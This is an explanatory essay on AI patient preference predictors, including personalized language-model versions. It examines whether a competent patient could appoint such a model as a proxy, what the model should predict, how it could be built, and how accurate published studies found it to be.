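# AI preference predictors as chosen proxies for competent people

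## What a preference predictor is and how a competent person could use one

A preference predictor is a computer model that estimates what a particular person would choose. Researchers in medical ethics proposed it for patients who can no longer make their own decisions, such as people in a coma or with advanced dementia. Researchers discuss two main designs. A patient preference predictor (PPP) uses survey data about people who resemble the patient. A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) uses material by or about the patient, such as emails and medical records, and would usually run on a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots.

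A competent person could also consult such a model or let it make the decision. Nearly all the published work concerns incapacitated patients, and its arguments apply only partly to competent people. To see which parts apply, it helps to start with how medical decisions are made for patients who have lost capacity.

### Deciding for someone who cannot decide

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision: to take in the relevant information, weigh the options, settle on one and communicate it. A person may have the capacity to choose between two painkillers but not to judge a risky operation. Someone who has capacity for a decision is competent to make it, and clinicians then rely on her to decide, usually after discussing it with her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which roughly a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults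 lacked capacity when key medical decisions came up.

Somebody else must then decide. This surrogate is usually a family member, either someone the patient named beforehand or the relative the law puts first. The patient may have left an advance directive, a document written while she had capacity that states who should decide for her or which treatments she wants. Where no clear directive exists, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have. By this standard, a husband who thinks dialysis would do his wife good should still refuse it if he believes she would have refused. He should turn to her best interests only if nobody can tell what she would have wanted. In the ranking that Funer and Hempeler describe, the patient's explicit earlier instructions come first, then preferences that others infer from her values and past choices, then best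 interests. A predictor's output belongs with the inferred preferences.

Most people never write a directive, and directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. Surrogates are frequently wrong about what the patient wanted. *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) reports that at least a third of surrogates experience emotional stress and burden from helping to make the decision. Proponents of predictors hoped to reduce both the errors and the distress.

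### From population surveys to a model of one patient

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler described an early version in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). They imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. Nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. His doctor enters his condition and characteristics into a computer, which uses what similar people say they would want to estimate how likely he is to want the drugs. The data for such fine distinctions did not exist, so they tested a single rule for everybody. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of reaching a state in which he could reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise decline it. This crude rule predicted preferences about as well as surrogates did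 in hypothetical cases.

To build a more detailed predictor, Rid and Wendler would put about 110 to 130 questions to a representative sample of adults. Some questions cover the respondent's age, education, religion, health, attitudes to death and experience of illness in the family. The rest present 10 to 20 scenarios in which the respondent imagines having lost capacity. Each scenario specifies how impaired the patient is, how burdensome and risky the treatment would be, what outcomes could follow, how likely each is and how long it would last. Respondents say whether they would want the treatment and how strongly they feel about it. A statistical model then links their characteristics to their answers. Suppose a 57-year-old woman with a college education is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The model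 would estimate her choice from how her characteristics correlate with preferences in similar circumstances.

The two authors proposed that clinicians and surrogates use this tool only when they know neither what the patient wanted nor which treatment would best serve her clinical interests. Their companion paper, *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions* (2014), places the PPP within shared decision-making between clinicians and surrogates. Its prediction could serve as one more piece of information, as a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that only a compelling reason can override.

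Critics objected that a forecast from age, sex and schooling may be right on average and still have nothing to do with the patient's own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed the P4 in reply. The paper opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might predict that most young women of her background would not, while the P4, trained on her own writing, might indicate that she would.

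The proposed technique is fine-tuning, in which developers take a language model already trained on a vast body of text and train it further on a smaller one, so that its outputs shift towards the patterns in the new material. For a P4, that material could be the person's emails, posts and transcribed conversations with doctors, or her answers, while competent, to questions about hypothetical treatments. It could also come from discrete choice experiments, in which she repeatedly chooses between options that trade one good against another, perhaps in a phone game. If she has already lost capacity, relatives could answer questions about her. Developers could also start from a base model trained on population data, which would combine the two designs. They could give the medically relevant texts more weight by repeating them more often in training. The finished model would predict which treatment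 she would want, how she would want the decision made (for instance, how much say her family should have), and how certain and strong these preferences are.

Earp and colleagues also meant their tool to support decisions. People should be able to say beforehand whether they want a P4 at all, which data it may use and how much weight its predictions should carry against those of relatives. In a later reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend that hospitals at first use it only for decision support, with explicit consent for each type of data. They had not yet finished and formally tested their own prototype, though another team had built a related one with different machine-learning methods.

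Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personal data don't solve the problem. If a patient's writings contain clear evidence of what she would want, the people deciding should look at that evidence directly, with its date and context. If they contain none, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, in wording that sounds like hers. Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool that retrieves the patient's own statements word for word and leaves the decision to relatives and clinicians. The dilemma is probably too sharp, since fifty remarks that never mention ventilators may together reveal a good deal about how someone weighs dependence against living longer. But the imitated voice is a real danger, including for a competent person who hears "herself" recommend a treatment.

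### When the person can still be asked

Both designs are meant for a patient who cannot make a decision now and left no usable decision in advance. Earp and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the use of a PPP or P4 is "predicated on the absence of sufficient advance information". A good estimate of what the patient would have decided is then the closest thing available. That justification disappears if she can understand and speak, because her doctor can ask her.

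Besides yielding better evidence, asking a competent patient lets her authorise a treatment. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that a competent patient's informed choice is "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". A prediction that she would say yes, however confident, does not authorise the treatment by itself.

In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) observe that prediction looks futile to anyone who understands autonomy as the patient's own activity of getting informed, considering the options, and forming and expressing a decision. They note that neither the program nor a human surrogate supports that activity. This objection has little force for unconscious patients, since no such support could reach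 them. It has more force for a competent patient, because her doctor can explain the options again and she can take a week to think.

So letting a model decide for a competent person needs another justification, and the obvious candidate is that she chose the arrangement. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed something similar in 2007, when they suggested that competent people could mark on an advance directive whether they would rather have a named surrogate or the treatment indicator decide for them after they lose capacity. Letting the indicator decide while a person is still competent goes well beyond that proposal.

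### One choice and four ways to use a prediction

Suppose a competent 64-year-old patient has two medically acceptable treatment options. Treatment A offers six more months of expected survival than treatment B, but its risk of a lasting side effect is 20 percentage points higher. She asks a model of her values to choose for her.

Her oncologist or surgeon cannot settle this from the medical facts. It is one of the cases Earp and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, where no option is medically superior and everything depends on how the patient weighs, say, a longer life against a better one. Some rough arithmetic shows what the model would have to find out. Let *c* be the number of months of expected survival she would give up to be certain of avoiding the side effect. The extra 20 points of risk then cost her 0.2 × *c* months, and treatment A is the better choice for her only if

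6 > 0.2 × *c*, that is, if *c* < 30.

She should take A if she would give up two years to be safe from the side effect, and B if she would give up three. This calculation assumes that she values every month equally and minds a risk in proportion to its size, which few people do. Still, the right choice depends on how much time she herself would give up to avoid the side effect.

At a minimum, she could treat the model's prediction as information. If it predicts that she would probably prefer B, she could consider that or ignore it, as she might a remark from an old friend. Related research already serves patients who have capacity. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their own pain, mobility or quality of life after an operation or other medical event, most often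 orthopedic surgery. The predictions were mostly poor to moderate, and none of the studies examined whether they changed clinical practice. Such a forecast would estimate how she might find life with the side effect, rather than what she would choose. Marchegiani's search tool could also help her by finding what she wrote ten years ago about her father's last illness.

She could also ask for a draft. Earp and colleagues collected suggestions from their commentators, including a P4 that fills in an advance directive automatically, for the person to approve or edit before she loses capacity. In this case, the draft might set out her reasons on one page and end with a choice of B. It has no force until she adopts it. Once she has read it, changed what she disagrees with and signed it, the decision is hers, no matter who wrote the first version. If she signs it without reading it, she is doing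 almost the same thing as letting the model decide.

A recommendation goes further than information because it favors one option. The model's output is "take B", and she accepts or refuses. Refusing may be hard. Language models produce confident prose whether or not the evidence behind it is good, a risk Earp and colleagues acknowledged in their first paper, and she may start to feel that she owes a reason for disagreeing with a model of herself. Some arrangements go beyond advice. If her hospital schedules treatment B unless she objects by Friday, her silence puts the prediction into effect. This is Rid and Wendler's weak default, with the patient in the surrogate's place.

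With a binding choice, a competent person tells her doctors in advance to give her whichever treatment the model selects. Only this use makes the model a chosen proxy, meaning a model that a competent person authorises to settle a decision and not merely to advise on it. By authorising the model, she appoints it. She may keep the power to revoke the appointment, as long as the treatment can go ahead without a further decision from her. Neither Rid and Wendler nor Earp and colleagues propose this for people who have capacity.

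### Why someone might want a chosen proxy

One reason to use a predictor is to avoid the burden of deciding. Earp and colleagues mention that the psychological burden of deciding about one's own end-of-life care makes it harder to write good advance directives, and a patient who must choose today presumably faces the same burden. Most of the evidence on such burdens comes from surrogates. In the research that Rid and Wendler review, surrogates who felt sure of the patient's wishes sometimes described themselves as reporting a decision rather than making one, and their confidence eased their distress. A patient might hope for the same relief if she were only carrying out a model's choice of B. The comparison is loose, though, because a surrogate's anxiety is largely about having guessed wrong for someone else. The patient has appointed the model herself, and if the side effect occurs, she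 may regret appointing it as bitterly as she would have regretted making the choice herself.

She may also distrust her own judgment under pressure. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of 16 publications, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) include among the arguments against predictors that distress, fear, poor understanding of the options and pressure from family or clinicians sometimes lead patients to choose against their own values. For a competent person, the same observation can count in favour of a proxy. Earp and colleagues give the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles keeps her from consenting to intravenous medicine that fits everything else she cares about. Someone who knows that she panics in hospitals might reasonably think that a model built from her calmer weeks will reflect her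 values better than her own choice on the day. This argument works better for fear than for the other causes, since poor understanding calls for a clearer explanation and a relative who is pressuring her can be asked to leave the room.

Lack of time is a weaker reason, at least for her, because someone choosing between two planned treatments usually has days or weeks. Refolo and colleagues list saved time and effort among the advantages that proponents claim, but in the setting of a ward where relatives must work out the wishes of a patient who cannot speak. Speed would matter more to someone facing many small decisions that each need an answer the same day.

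Nobody knows how many people would want such an arrangement. In one survey that Refolo and colleagues describe, 78.9% of 1,169 respondents said they would want a predictor to play a part in decisions about them if a car accident had left them incapacitated, and 15.2% were opposed. But a person could want a model's help while unconscious and still never want it to decide for them while awake.

Not all of these motives call for a binding choice. If the 64-year-old patient mainly wants to avoid the work of comparing A with B, a recommendation is enough. If she dreads being the one who decides, a recommendation doesn't help, because she must still accept or reject it. And if she fears that panic will overturn her judgment, a recommendation offers little protection, because she can reject it in the same panic.

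## Choosing what the model should predict

A patient who lets a model choose her treatment would probably tell it to decide "as I would", which could mean at least four things. She might mean the choice she would make if her doctor asked her this afternoon, or the one she would make once she had calmed down and understood the options. She might mean the choice that best fits what she has cared about all her life, even if she would be reluctant to make it herself. Or she may care mainly about how the decision is made, and accept any result of a process she approves of.

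All four often lead to the same treatment, but they can diverge, so a developer has to know which one the model should predict before collecting any data.

### Four targets for one patient

In the earlier example, treatment A offers the 64-year-old patient longer survival, and treatment B offers her a lower risk of a lasting side effect. A is better for her if *c*, the number of months of life she would give up to be certain of avoiding the side effect, is below 30.

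Suppose the side effect is permanent numbness in the fingers, and she has played the organ in her church for forty years. She has often said that she would rather die sooner than stop playing. Since the diagnosis, though, she has been terrified of dying and would take anything that promised more time. Her daughter, whom she has always found hard to disappoint, is begging her to take every month she can get. We can use illustrative figures to calculate four different values of *c* for this same woman.

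| What the model predicts | *c*, in months | Cost to her of the extra risk (0.2 × *c*) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her choice today | 10 | 2 months | A |
| Her choice if informed and calm | 27 | 5.4 months | A |
| The choice that best fits her commitments | 40 | 8 months | B |
| The result of the process she prefers | 35 | 7 months | B |

Today's value is low because she is panicking. Once she has calmed down and talked to people who live with numb fingers, she minds the side effect more, but she still gives in to her daughter and takes A. A model that predicts her commitments also discounts her difficulty in saying no, so it selects B. She has asked for a process that relies solely on what she wrote before she fell ill, and an estimate from that material happens to be 35.

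The hypothetical way in which the organist becomes informed and calm matters. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, discusses Sarah Moss's example of an unconscious believer who would have lost his faith if he had been awake. Asking what he would choose if awake therefore means asking what a man with different convictions would choose. The same problem could arise for the organist if we imagine her calmed by six months of counselling that also changed what she wanted from life. Enoch mentions that we could instead ask what an ideal adviser would recommend for the person as she actually is. Such an adviser might tell a terrified woman to take A, because she is the one who will lie awake after choosing B.

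### Schwan's question and the fear of needles

The P4's designers did not separate these targets at first. In their 2024 paper, Earp and colleagues describe the surrogate's task both as choosing what the patient would choose and as finding the course of action she would endorse, though people do not endorse everything they choose. In a commentary on that paper, Ben Schwan asked whether the P4 should predict the choice the individual would make if she had capacity or the choice most consistent with her values and fundamental commitments.

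In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues argue that the P4 should predict a patient's values rather than her choices. They do not want it to reproduce decisions that come from irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing emotional state. Their example is the patient with the morbid fear of needles. An accurate model of her choices would predict that she refuses the intravenous medicine, but they would not withhold it for that reason. They expect values and choices to agree in most cases and to differ only when a psychological barrier or momentary lapse gets in the way.

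A year earlier, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, had said that the tool should find deeper values rather than "surface choices". But they also described the tool as inferring the patient's values and then using them to predict what she would choose. That procedure gives a single answer only if the patient's choices follow from her values.

To put the 2026 answer into practice, a developer needs some way to tell a fear from a value. Enoch compares two patients who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. One is anxious about needles, and the other is a Christian Scientist who, in Enoch's example, objects to transfusions on religious grounds. Enoch stipulates that both want equally strongly to avoid the transfusion and that each would drop the refusal if fully rational, so neither the strength of the refusal nor its irrationality distinguishes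 the two cases.

Enoch finds the difference in how each patient regards the desire. The anxious man would like to be rid of his fear and have his love of life win out over it, while the Christian Scientist wants to keep her commitment and have it govern what she does. Enoch takes this idea of desires about desires from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Enoch writes that transfusing the Christian Scientist against her will is "a kind of an assault on the self", whereas the anxious man's fear is peripheral to who he is.

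This test changes what counts as useful data. A medical record with ten refused injections shows only that the patient refuses injections. If she also paid a therapist to help her get over a fear of injections, a developer has some reason to treat the fear as an obstacle to what she wants. The Christian Scientist might also have refused ten injections, but her data would show years of churchgoing and no sign that she wishes she believed something else.

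### When the will is weaker than the commitment

In the needle case, correcting the patient's choice is easy to accept because it gets her a medicine she needs. Enoch describes another case in which the patient would die if his choice were corrected. A weak-willed Christian Scientist is as committed as any other, but he would give in and ask for a transfusion if he faced a serious risk of death.

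If this man is conscious and asks for blood, Enoch thinks doctors clearly should give it to him, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to his commitments, such as the value of his staying alive. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion and his likely choice counts in favour of it. Enoch admits that he doesn't know which verdict is more plausible. He suggests that the case differs from that of a believer who would have kept refusing blood, and also from that of a patient with no religious objection. If so, the man's commitments and his likely choice both carry some weight, and neither can replace the other.

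Taken literally, the 2026 answer counts against the transfusion, because Earp and colleagues want to filter out weakness of will. The man would then die for a principle he would have abandoned within the hour. This is hard to accept, which suggests that much of the needle case's appeal comes from the benefit of the medicine, not from the idea that values generally take priority over choices.

The organist resembles the weak-willed believer more than the needle patient. If the model is built to predict what her commitments favor, it selects B, and she loses six months of expected survival that she would have chosen to keep.

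### A patient who is there to object

Unlike an unconscious patient, she can also hear the result and reject it. Suppose the model selects B and she says she wants A. Even if the model is right about what the organ means to her, its choice is no longer what she would decide, in the ordinary sense of the words, and a doctor who gives her B because the model selected it overrules her.

Earp and colleagues exclude this use of their tool. In the 2025 paper they hold that the current choices of competent patients have "clear priority", and that nobody should use the P4 to override people who can still decide for themselves. They were answering Marco Annoni's objection that if acting on a patient's presumed values were enough to respect her autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever it fitted her values. They reply that deceiving a competent patient undermines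 her ability to choose, which an incapacitated patient lacks. So their preference for values over predicted choices applies to incapacitated patients, and extending it to competent people would need further argument.

In an example from Enoch, someone finds what looks like a mistake in a composer's score. If she is away, they may even respect her authority over the piece by correcting it. If she is there and insists that it is not a mistake, others might still want to change it, perhaps out of loyalty to her deepest musical commitments, but they cannot claim to be respecting her sovereignty, meaning her final say over what is hers.

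Such conflicts should be less common among competent people. Schwan argues that decision-making capacity matters because, when a patient has it, respecting her control over her own affairs and respecting her commitments are more likely to lead to the same decision. Still, a frightened patient can have capacity and choose against her commitments.

A model that predicts a patient's commitments would also hold her to a stricter standard than her doctors do. White (2017), in *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, observes that bioethicists often regard authenticity, a special relation between a desire and the self, as irrelevant to medical ethics and too strict to use in practice. When a competent patient asks for a treatment, her oncologist does not usually investigate whether she is only trying to please her daughter. The patient may choose the stricter standard for herself,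 just as a smoker may ask her husband to hide the cigarettes, but a developer should not impose it on her.

A developer also can't easily tell which of the organist's motives are weaknesses. Enoch remarks that we may not want the state to diagnose citizens' deep commitments or to decide which parts of their selves are central and which are peripheral, and the same worry applies to a hospital's software. The organist's wish to please her daughter may be one of her deepest commitments. If so, *c* might be 20 rather than 40, and the model should select A. Her emails may fit equally well whether the wish is a weakness or a deep commitment. She is better placed to say which it is, although she might answer under the same pressure from her daughter.

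### Preferences about how the decision comes about

Some people care more about who decides, or how, than about which treatment they get. *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* (Mainz, 2022) bases an objection to predictors on such preferences. Mainz imagines Adam, who hasn't spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say if he ever loses capacity. Adam then has a severe brain haemorrhage. He would not want life support but has never told anyone. His mother guesses this correctly, while all his other relatives believe he would want to stay on it.

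If doctors honour Adam's wish to exclude his mother, they keep him on life support that he would have refused. If they follow only his treatment preference, perhaps with the help of a PPP, they withdraw life support. Mainz sees no principled reason to put the treatment preference ahead of the process preference when nobody knows which is stronger. He thinks that ignoring the process preference would be worse in Adam's case.

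Mainz notes that a minority of patients would prefer that nobody use a PPP for them. Defenders of the PPP argue for using it by default, citing evidence that most patients care more about which treatment they receive than about how others select it. Mainz doubts that these defenders would accept similar survey results as grounds for a default on a question such as life support. Predicting which patients would object doesn't help much, because the best way to find out whether a patient would have wanted a PPP may be to run one, and the patient might have objected to that use too. The P4 has the same problem, because predicting how a patient would want the decision made is no help if the patient would not have wanted a P4 used at all.

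A competent person can stop the regress by saying whether she wants the model as her proxy. If she appoints it, nobody has to predict whether she would have wanted it. If she decides against it, her sovereignty is at stake, as *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* notes, so her refusal is more than evidence of what she might prefer.

An appointment can also express trust. In *Autonomy, shared agency and prediction*, Um argues that a patient who designates a surrogate entrusts that person with responsibility for the decision, and does more than pick whoever is most likely to guess her preferences. It is less clear that a patient can entrust a decision to a model in this sense, though she can certainly prefer a model to her relatives.

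Appointing the model answers Mainz only to the extent that the organist has thought through the process it uses. Enoch reports a case from Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Likewise, the organist might be happy for the model to choose between A and B but resent its use of her letters to her late husband. Adam's conflict can also return in a new form. If she bans all material from after the diagnosis, the model can't use a note in which she says she has lost interest in the organ. Doctors would then have to choose between the process she asked for and the treatment she now prefers.

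### When there is no answer to predict

She may also be undecided, caring most about the organ on some days and about the extra months on others. In that case *c* has no exact value for a better model to find. Perhaps the most anyone can truthfully say is that it lies between 20 and 40. Since 30 falls inside that range, nothing about her favours one treatment over the other. If the range were 5 to 25, her indecision wouldn't matter, because every value in it favours A.

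Most models will produce a prediction anyway. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that she would choose B. She might have a settled preference for which the model has poor evidence, and then more letters or another interview would help. Or she might make up her mind only by thinking the matter over, and her choice would depend on whether she talked first to her daughter or to the choirmaster. In that case, more information about her past would not move the 60% towards certainty.

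Jeffrey Bishop objects that a P4 extrapolates linearly from existing data, leaving no room for spiritual insight, existential revelation or the influence of family love. Earp and colleagues (2026) reply that human surrogates also work from fixed memories. That is a fair reply about a patient in a coma, but the organist can still have the insight herself. If the model's prediction is used before she has made up her mind, she may never learn what she would have thought after a few more days.

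Commitments can be as unsettled as choices. Enoch describes a patient who deeply wants a transfusion but believes that her religion forbids her to consent to it, though not necessarily to receive it. He is unsure what she is most deeply committed to and whether doctors should give her the blood. If she appointed a model as her proxy, she would never have to consent to the transfusion herself, but her religion may also forbid appointing a model for that purpose.

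If a patient has no preference between two treatments, the model should return no answer, because picking one would misrepresent her. She could also supply a tie-breaking rule beforehand, such as choosing the treatment that offers the longer life or following her oncologist's advice. The model's answer would then come from a rule she had chosen, and calling it a prediction would be misleading.

### What a usable instruction must specify

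The organist could replace "decide as I would" with something like this:

> Choose the treatment that best fits what I cared about before I fell ill, above all my playing. Disregard my fear of dying, which I would like to be rid of, and my daughter's pleading, because I know I give in to her. Use my old letters and diaries and nothing written since the diagnosis. If I might choose either one, leave the choice to me.

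This specifies what the model should predict and lists the two motives she regards as weaknesses, so nobody else has to diagnose them. It also limits the material the model can use and covers the case in which she has no preference. She would still have to add what should happen if she asks for A on the day, because a model that predicts her commitments will sometimes give a different answer from hers.

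Even a careful instruction leaves the developer some freedom. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, separates the question of which inputs a predictor may use from how to weigh them, and adds that both can have more than one reasonable answer. He was writing about population-based predictors, but personal material raises the same difficulty. Suppose the organist's letters suggest a *c* of 52 and her diaries suggest 18. A developer who weighs them equally gets 35 and selects B. Another, who thinks people are franker in their diaries and counts those double, gets (52 + 2 × 18) / 3, or about 29, and selects A. Both have followed her instruction, so unless she sets the weights herself, her treatment depends on which developer the hospital hired.

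## Building the model and testing it against the person

A developer has to predict whether the organist would choose treatment A or treatment B, using what she wrote or her answers to questions she can still answer. Her letters and diaries will not contain a value for *c*, the number of months she would give up to be certain of keeping the feeling in her fingers. The developer could fine-tune a language model on her writing, or give an unaltered model the transcript of an interview with her. The developer could also fit a formula to her choices between imaginary treatments, or take her through medical dilemmas and record her reasons.

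### Fine-tuning on personal writing

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates which token comes next. To fine-tune one for the organist, a developer would transcribe her letters and diaries, cut them into passages and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. When the model gives the right token too low a probability, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token a little more likely. After enough training, the model writes much as she does. The developer then describes her diagnosis and the two treatments to the model and asks which treatment she would choose.

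The model is trained to continue her prose but will be used to predict her medical choices. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, doubts that learning to do the first makes a model good at the second. He points out that climate models also make predictions, and nobody expects one to predict medical preferences, however much data it has. The comparison goes too far, because a language model can at least process a description of a treatment, and GPT-4 has predicted choices between treatments better than chance. But GPT-4 worked from lists of earlier choices in its prompt and was not trained on private letters.

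Fine-tuning also discards context. Marchegiani explains that the model processes a sentence as a sequence of tokens, whether the writer was joking, angry or thirty years younger. If the organist told the choirmaster after a bad rehearsal that she would rather die than stop playing, the model gives that remark as much weight as the same words in a letter to her doctor. A developer could add the date and recipient to every passage, but this would not guarantee that the model gave the joke less weight. The accuracy of this method remains unknown until Earp and colleagues test their prototype.

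### Prompting with an interview or past answers

A prompt is the text a user gives a model before it responds. Instead of training the model, the developer can put a transcript of an interview with the organist, or a list of her past choices, into the prompt and ask what she would choose next. The organist can read the whole prompt, delete a paragraph she no longer agrees with and run it again. She can't do that with a fine-tuned model, because training has spread the content of her letters across millions of numbers.

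Marchegiani objects that years of personal records would not fit into a prompt. This is less of a problem now, since Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 described prompts of millions of tokens, enough for several decades of letters. Even if the letters fit, the model may not give each one its proper weight, because its weighting may depend on details unrelated to the person, such as the order of the letters.

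The largest test of this method is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each. They put each transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer surveys as that person would.

### Fitting a choice model

A choice model gives each treatment a score, called its utility and written *U*. It multiplies every feature of the treatment by a weight and adds up the results. It then turns the scores of two treatments into the probability that the person chooses A:

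P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(U_A - U_B)))

If the scores are equal, P(A) is 0.5. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer P(A) gets to 1.

Suppose the organist's weights, invented for this example, are 0.10 for each month of expected survival and -0.04 for each percentage point of risk. A's six extra months add 0.60 and its 20 extra points of risk subtract 0.80, so U_A - U_B is -0.20, P(A) is 0.45 and the model narrowly selects B. If the risk weight is half as large, -0.02, the difference becomes +0.20, P(A) rises to 0.55 and the model selects A.

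The same weights determine *c*. Going from a certain side effect to no risk is a change of 100 points, worth 100 × 0.04 = 4 units of utility. Each month is worth 0.10 units, so *c* is 40 months. Halving the risk weight lowers *c* to 20, below the threshold of 30, so the choice flips.

If both weights were five times as large, *c* would still be 40, but P(A) would fall from 0.45 to 0.27. So the ratio of the weights describes the trade-off she makes, and their overall size describes how consistently she makes it. A probability near one half could mean that she finds the two treatments almost equally good, or that her answers are erratic.

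To estimate the weights, the developer shows her a series of imaginary pairs and searches for the weights that make her answers most probable. Say she accepts 20 extra points of risk for 12 more months but refuses the same risk for 4 more months. The original weights give that combination of answers a probability of 0.36, and the version with the halved risk weight gives it 0.34. The two sets of weights lead to different choices between A and B, but her two answers barely help the developer tell which set fits her better.

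More questions would help, but the number needed depends on how consistently she answers. With weights this small, she would have to answer roughly 150 questions offering six months for 20 points before the odds between the two versions reached 20 to 1. With weights five times as large, she would need about seven. Each question restates her decision in slightly different words. This is not a drawback for a patient who answers years before she loses capacity, but a competent woman who wants to be spared the decision would have to make it about seven times, even with the larger weights, before the model could make it for her.

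### Using dilemmas to elicit reasons

A choice model includes only the features its developer thought of. If the developer enters "risk of a lasting side effect", the formula treats numb fingers and numb toes alike, which is a serious mistake for an organist who plays with both hands. Asking her for her reasons would reveal the mistake.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tried this with 15 people aged 41 to 68 in Singapore. Participants picked the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated on two ten-point scales how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They worked through five scenarios about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each scenario, they chose for or against CPR and gave reasons before seeing what GPT-4o recommended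 on their behalf and why. They then said whether they agreed and what it had overlooked. The software added this feedback to the prompt for the next scenario, but included only the latest round.

The exercise brought out considerations that a fixed form would have missed. One participant asked what kind of stroke the scenario meant, and another pointed out that dementia was missing. Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one of their settings during the exercise. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project at the National University of Singapore, takes a similar approach. Its developers describe a "patient co-pilot" that uses scenarios to learn how someone's priorities change with circumstances and displays the values behind each recommendation.

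However, reasons may improve understanding more than accuracy. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), researchers asked community members about their preferences for allocating donor hearts, and some respondents also explained their answers in writing. Language models given these explanations predicted the respondents' choices no better than a simple weighted sum did. The weighted sum was more accurate for people who had written explanations, perhaps because they paid more attention and answered more consistently. The organist's reasons may be most useful for telling the developer which features belong in the formula.

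### What the accuracy studies found

The usual benchmark for a predictor is a human surrogate. In a 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than others. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, cite this research when they call for better ways of making surrogate decisions.

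Starke, Jox and others later built their own predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). Using data on 1,811 participants in the Swiss part of a large survey of older Europeans, they trained three models to predict whether a person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, another used information that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. The researchers split the participants into five groups and tested each model on each group after training it on the other four. All three models predicted the participants' preferences more accurately than the participants' own partners did, and accuracy reached 70.6%. The models were not language models, and they learned mostly from other people's answers.

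Several experiments gave GPT-4 a patient's earlier choices and asked it to predict the next one. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, used 50 synthetic patients, whose answers a computer generated from patterns in a survey of people who had had cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 received 28 of the answers and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of sample questions, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

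GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. This is a problem for proxies, because people are most likely to hand over close decisions. For the organist with a P(A) of 0.45, even a model with perfectly accurate weights would predict the choice correctly only 55% of the time.

The 50 synthetic patients also had much the same preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 can tell one person from another. The same group tested that in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), with 605 synthetic patients whose preferences varied as those of real patients had in a study of kidney transplants. GPT-4 predicted a further choice correctly for 75.5% of them when given one earlier choice, and for 80.0% when given five. Since it reached most of that accuracy with only one earlier choice, much of the accuracy probably came from preferences that nearly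 everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney to work for longer. Synthetic patients are also easier to predict than real ones, because they choose by a formula with some random variation and never panic or misread a question.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' predictions against real people's choices about kidney allocation. The 132 participants each made 40 choices about which of two patients should get the only available kidney, given the patients' ages, drinking habits and number of dependent children. For each participant, the researchers put 20 of the choices into the prompt and asked eight language models to predict the other 20. They also fitted two simple statistical models to the same 20 choices from each participant. The table gives some of the results.

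| Method | Accuracy without the person's choices | Accuracy with 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | | 76.6% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | | 82.4% |

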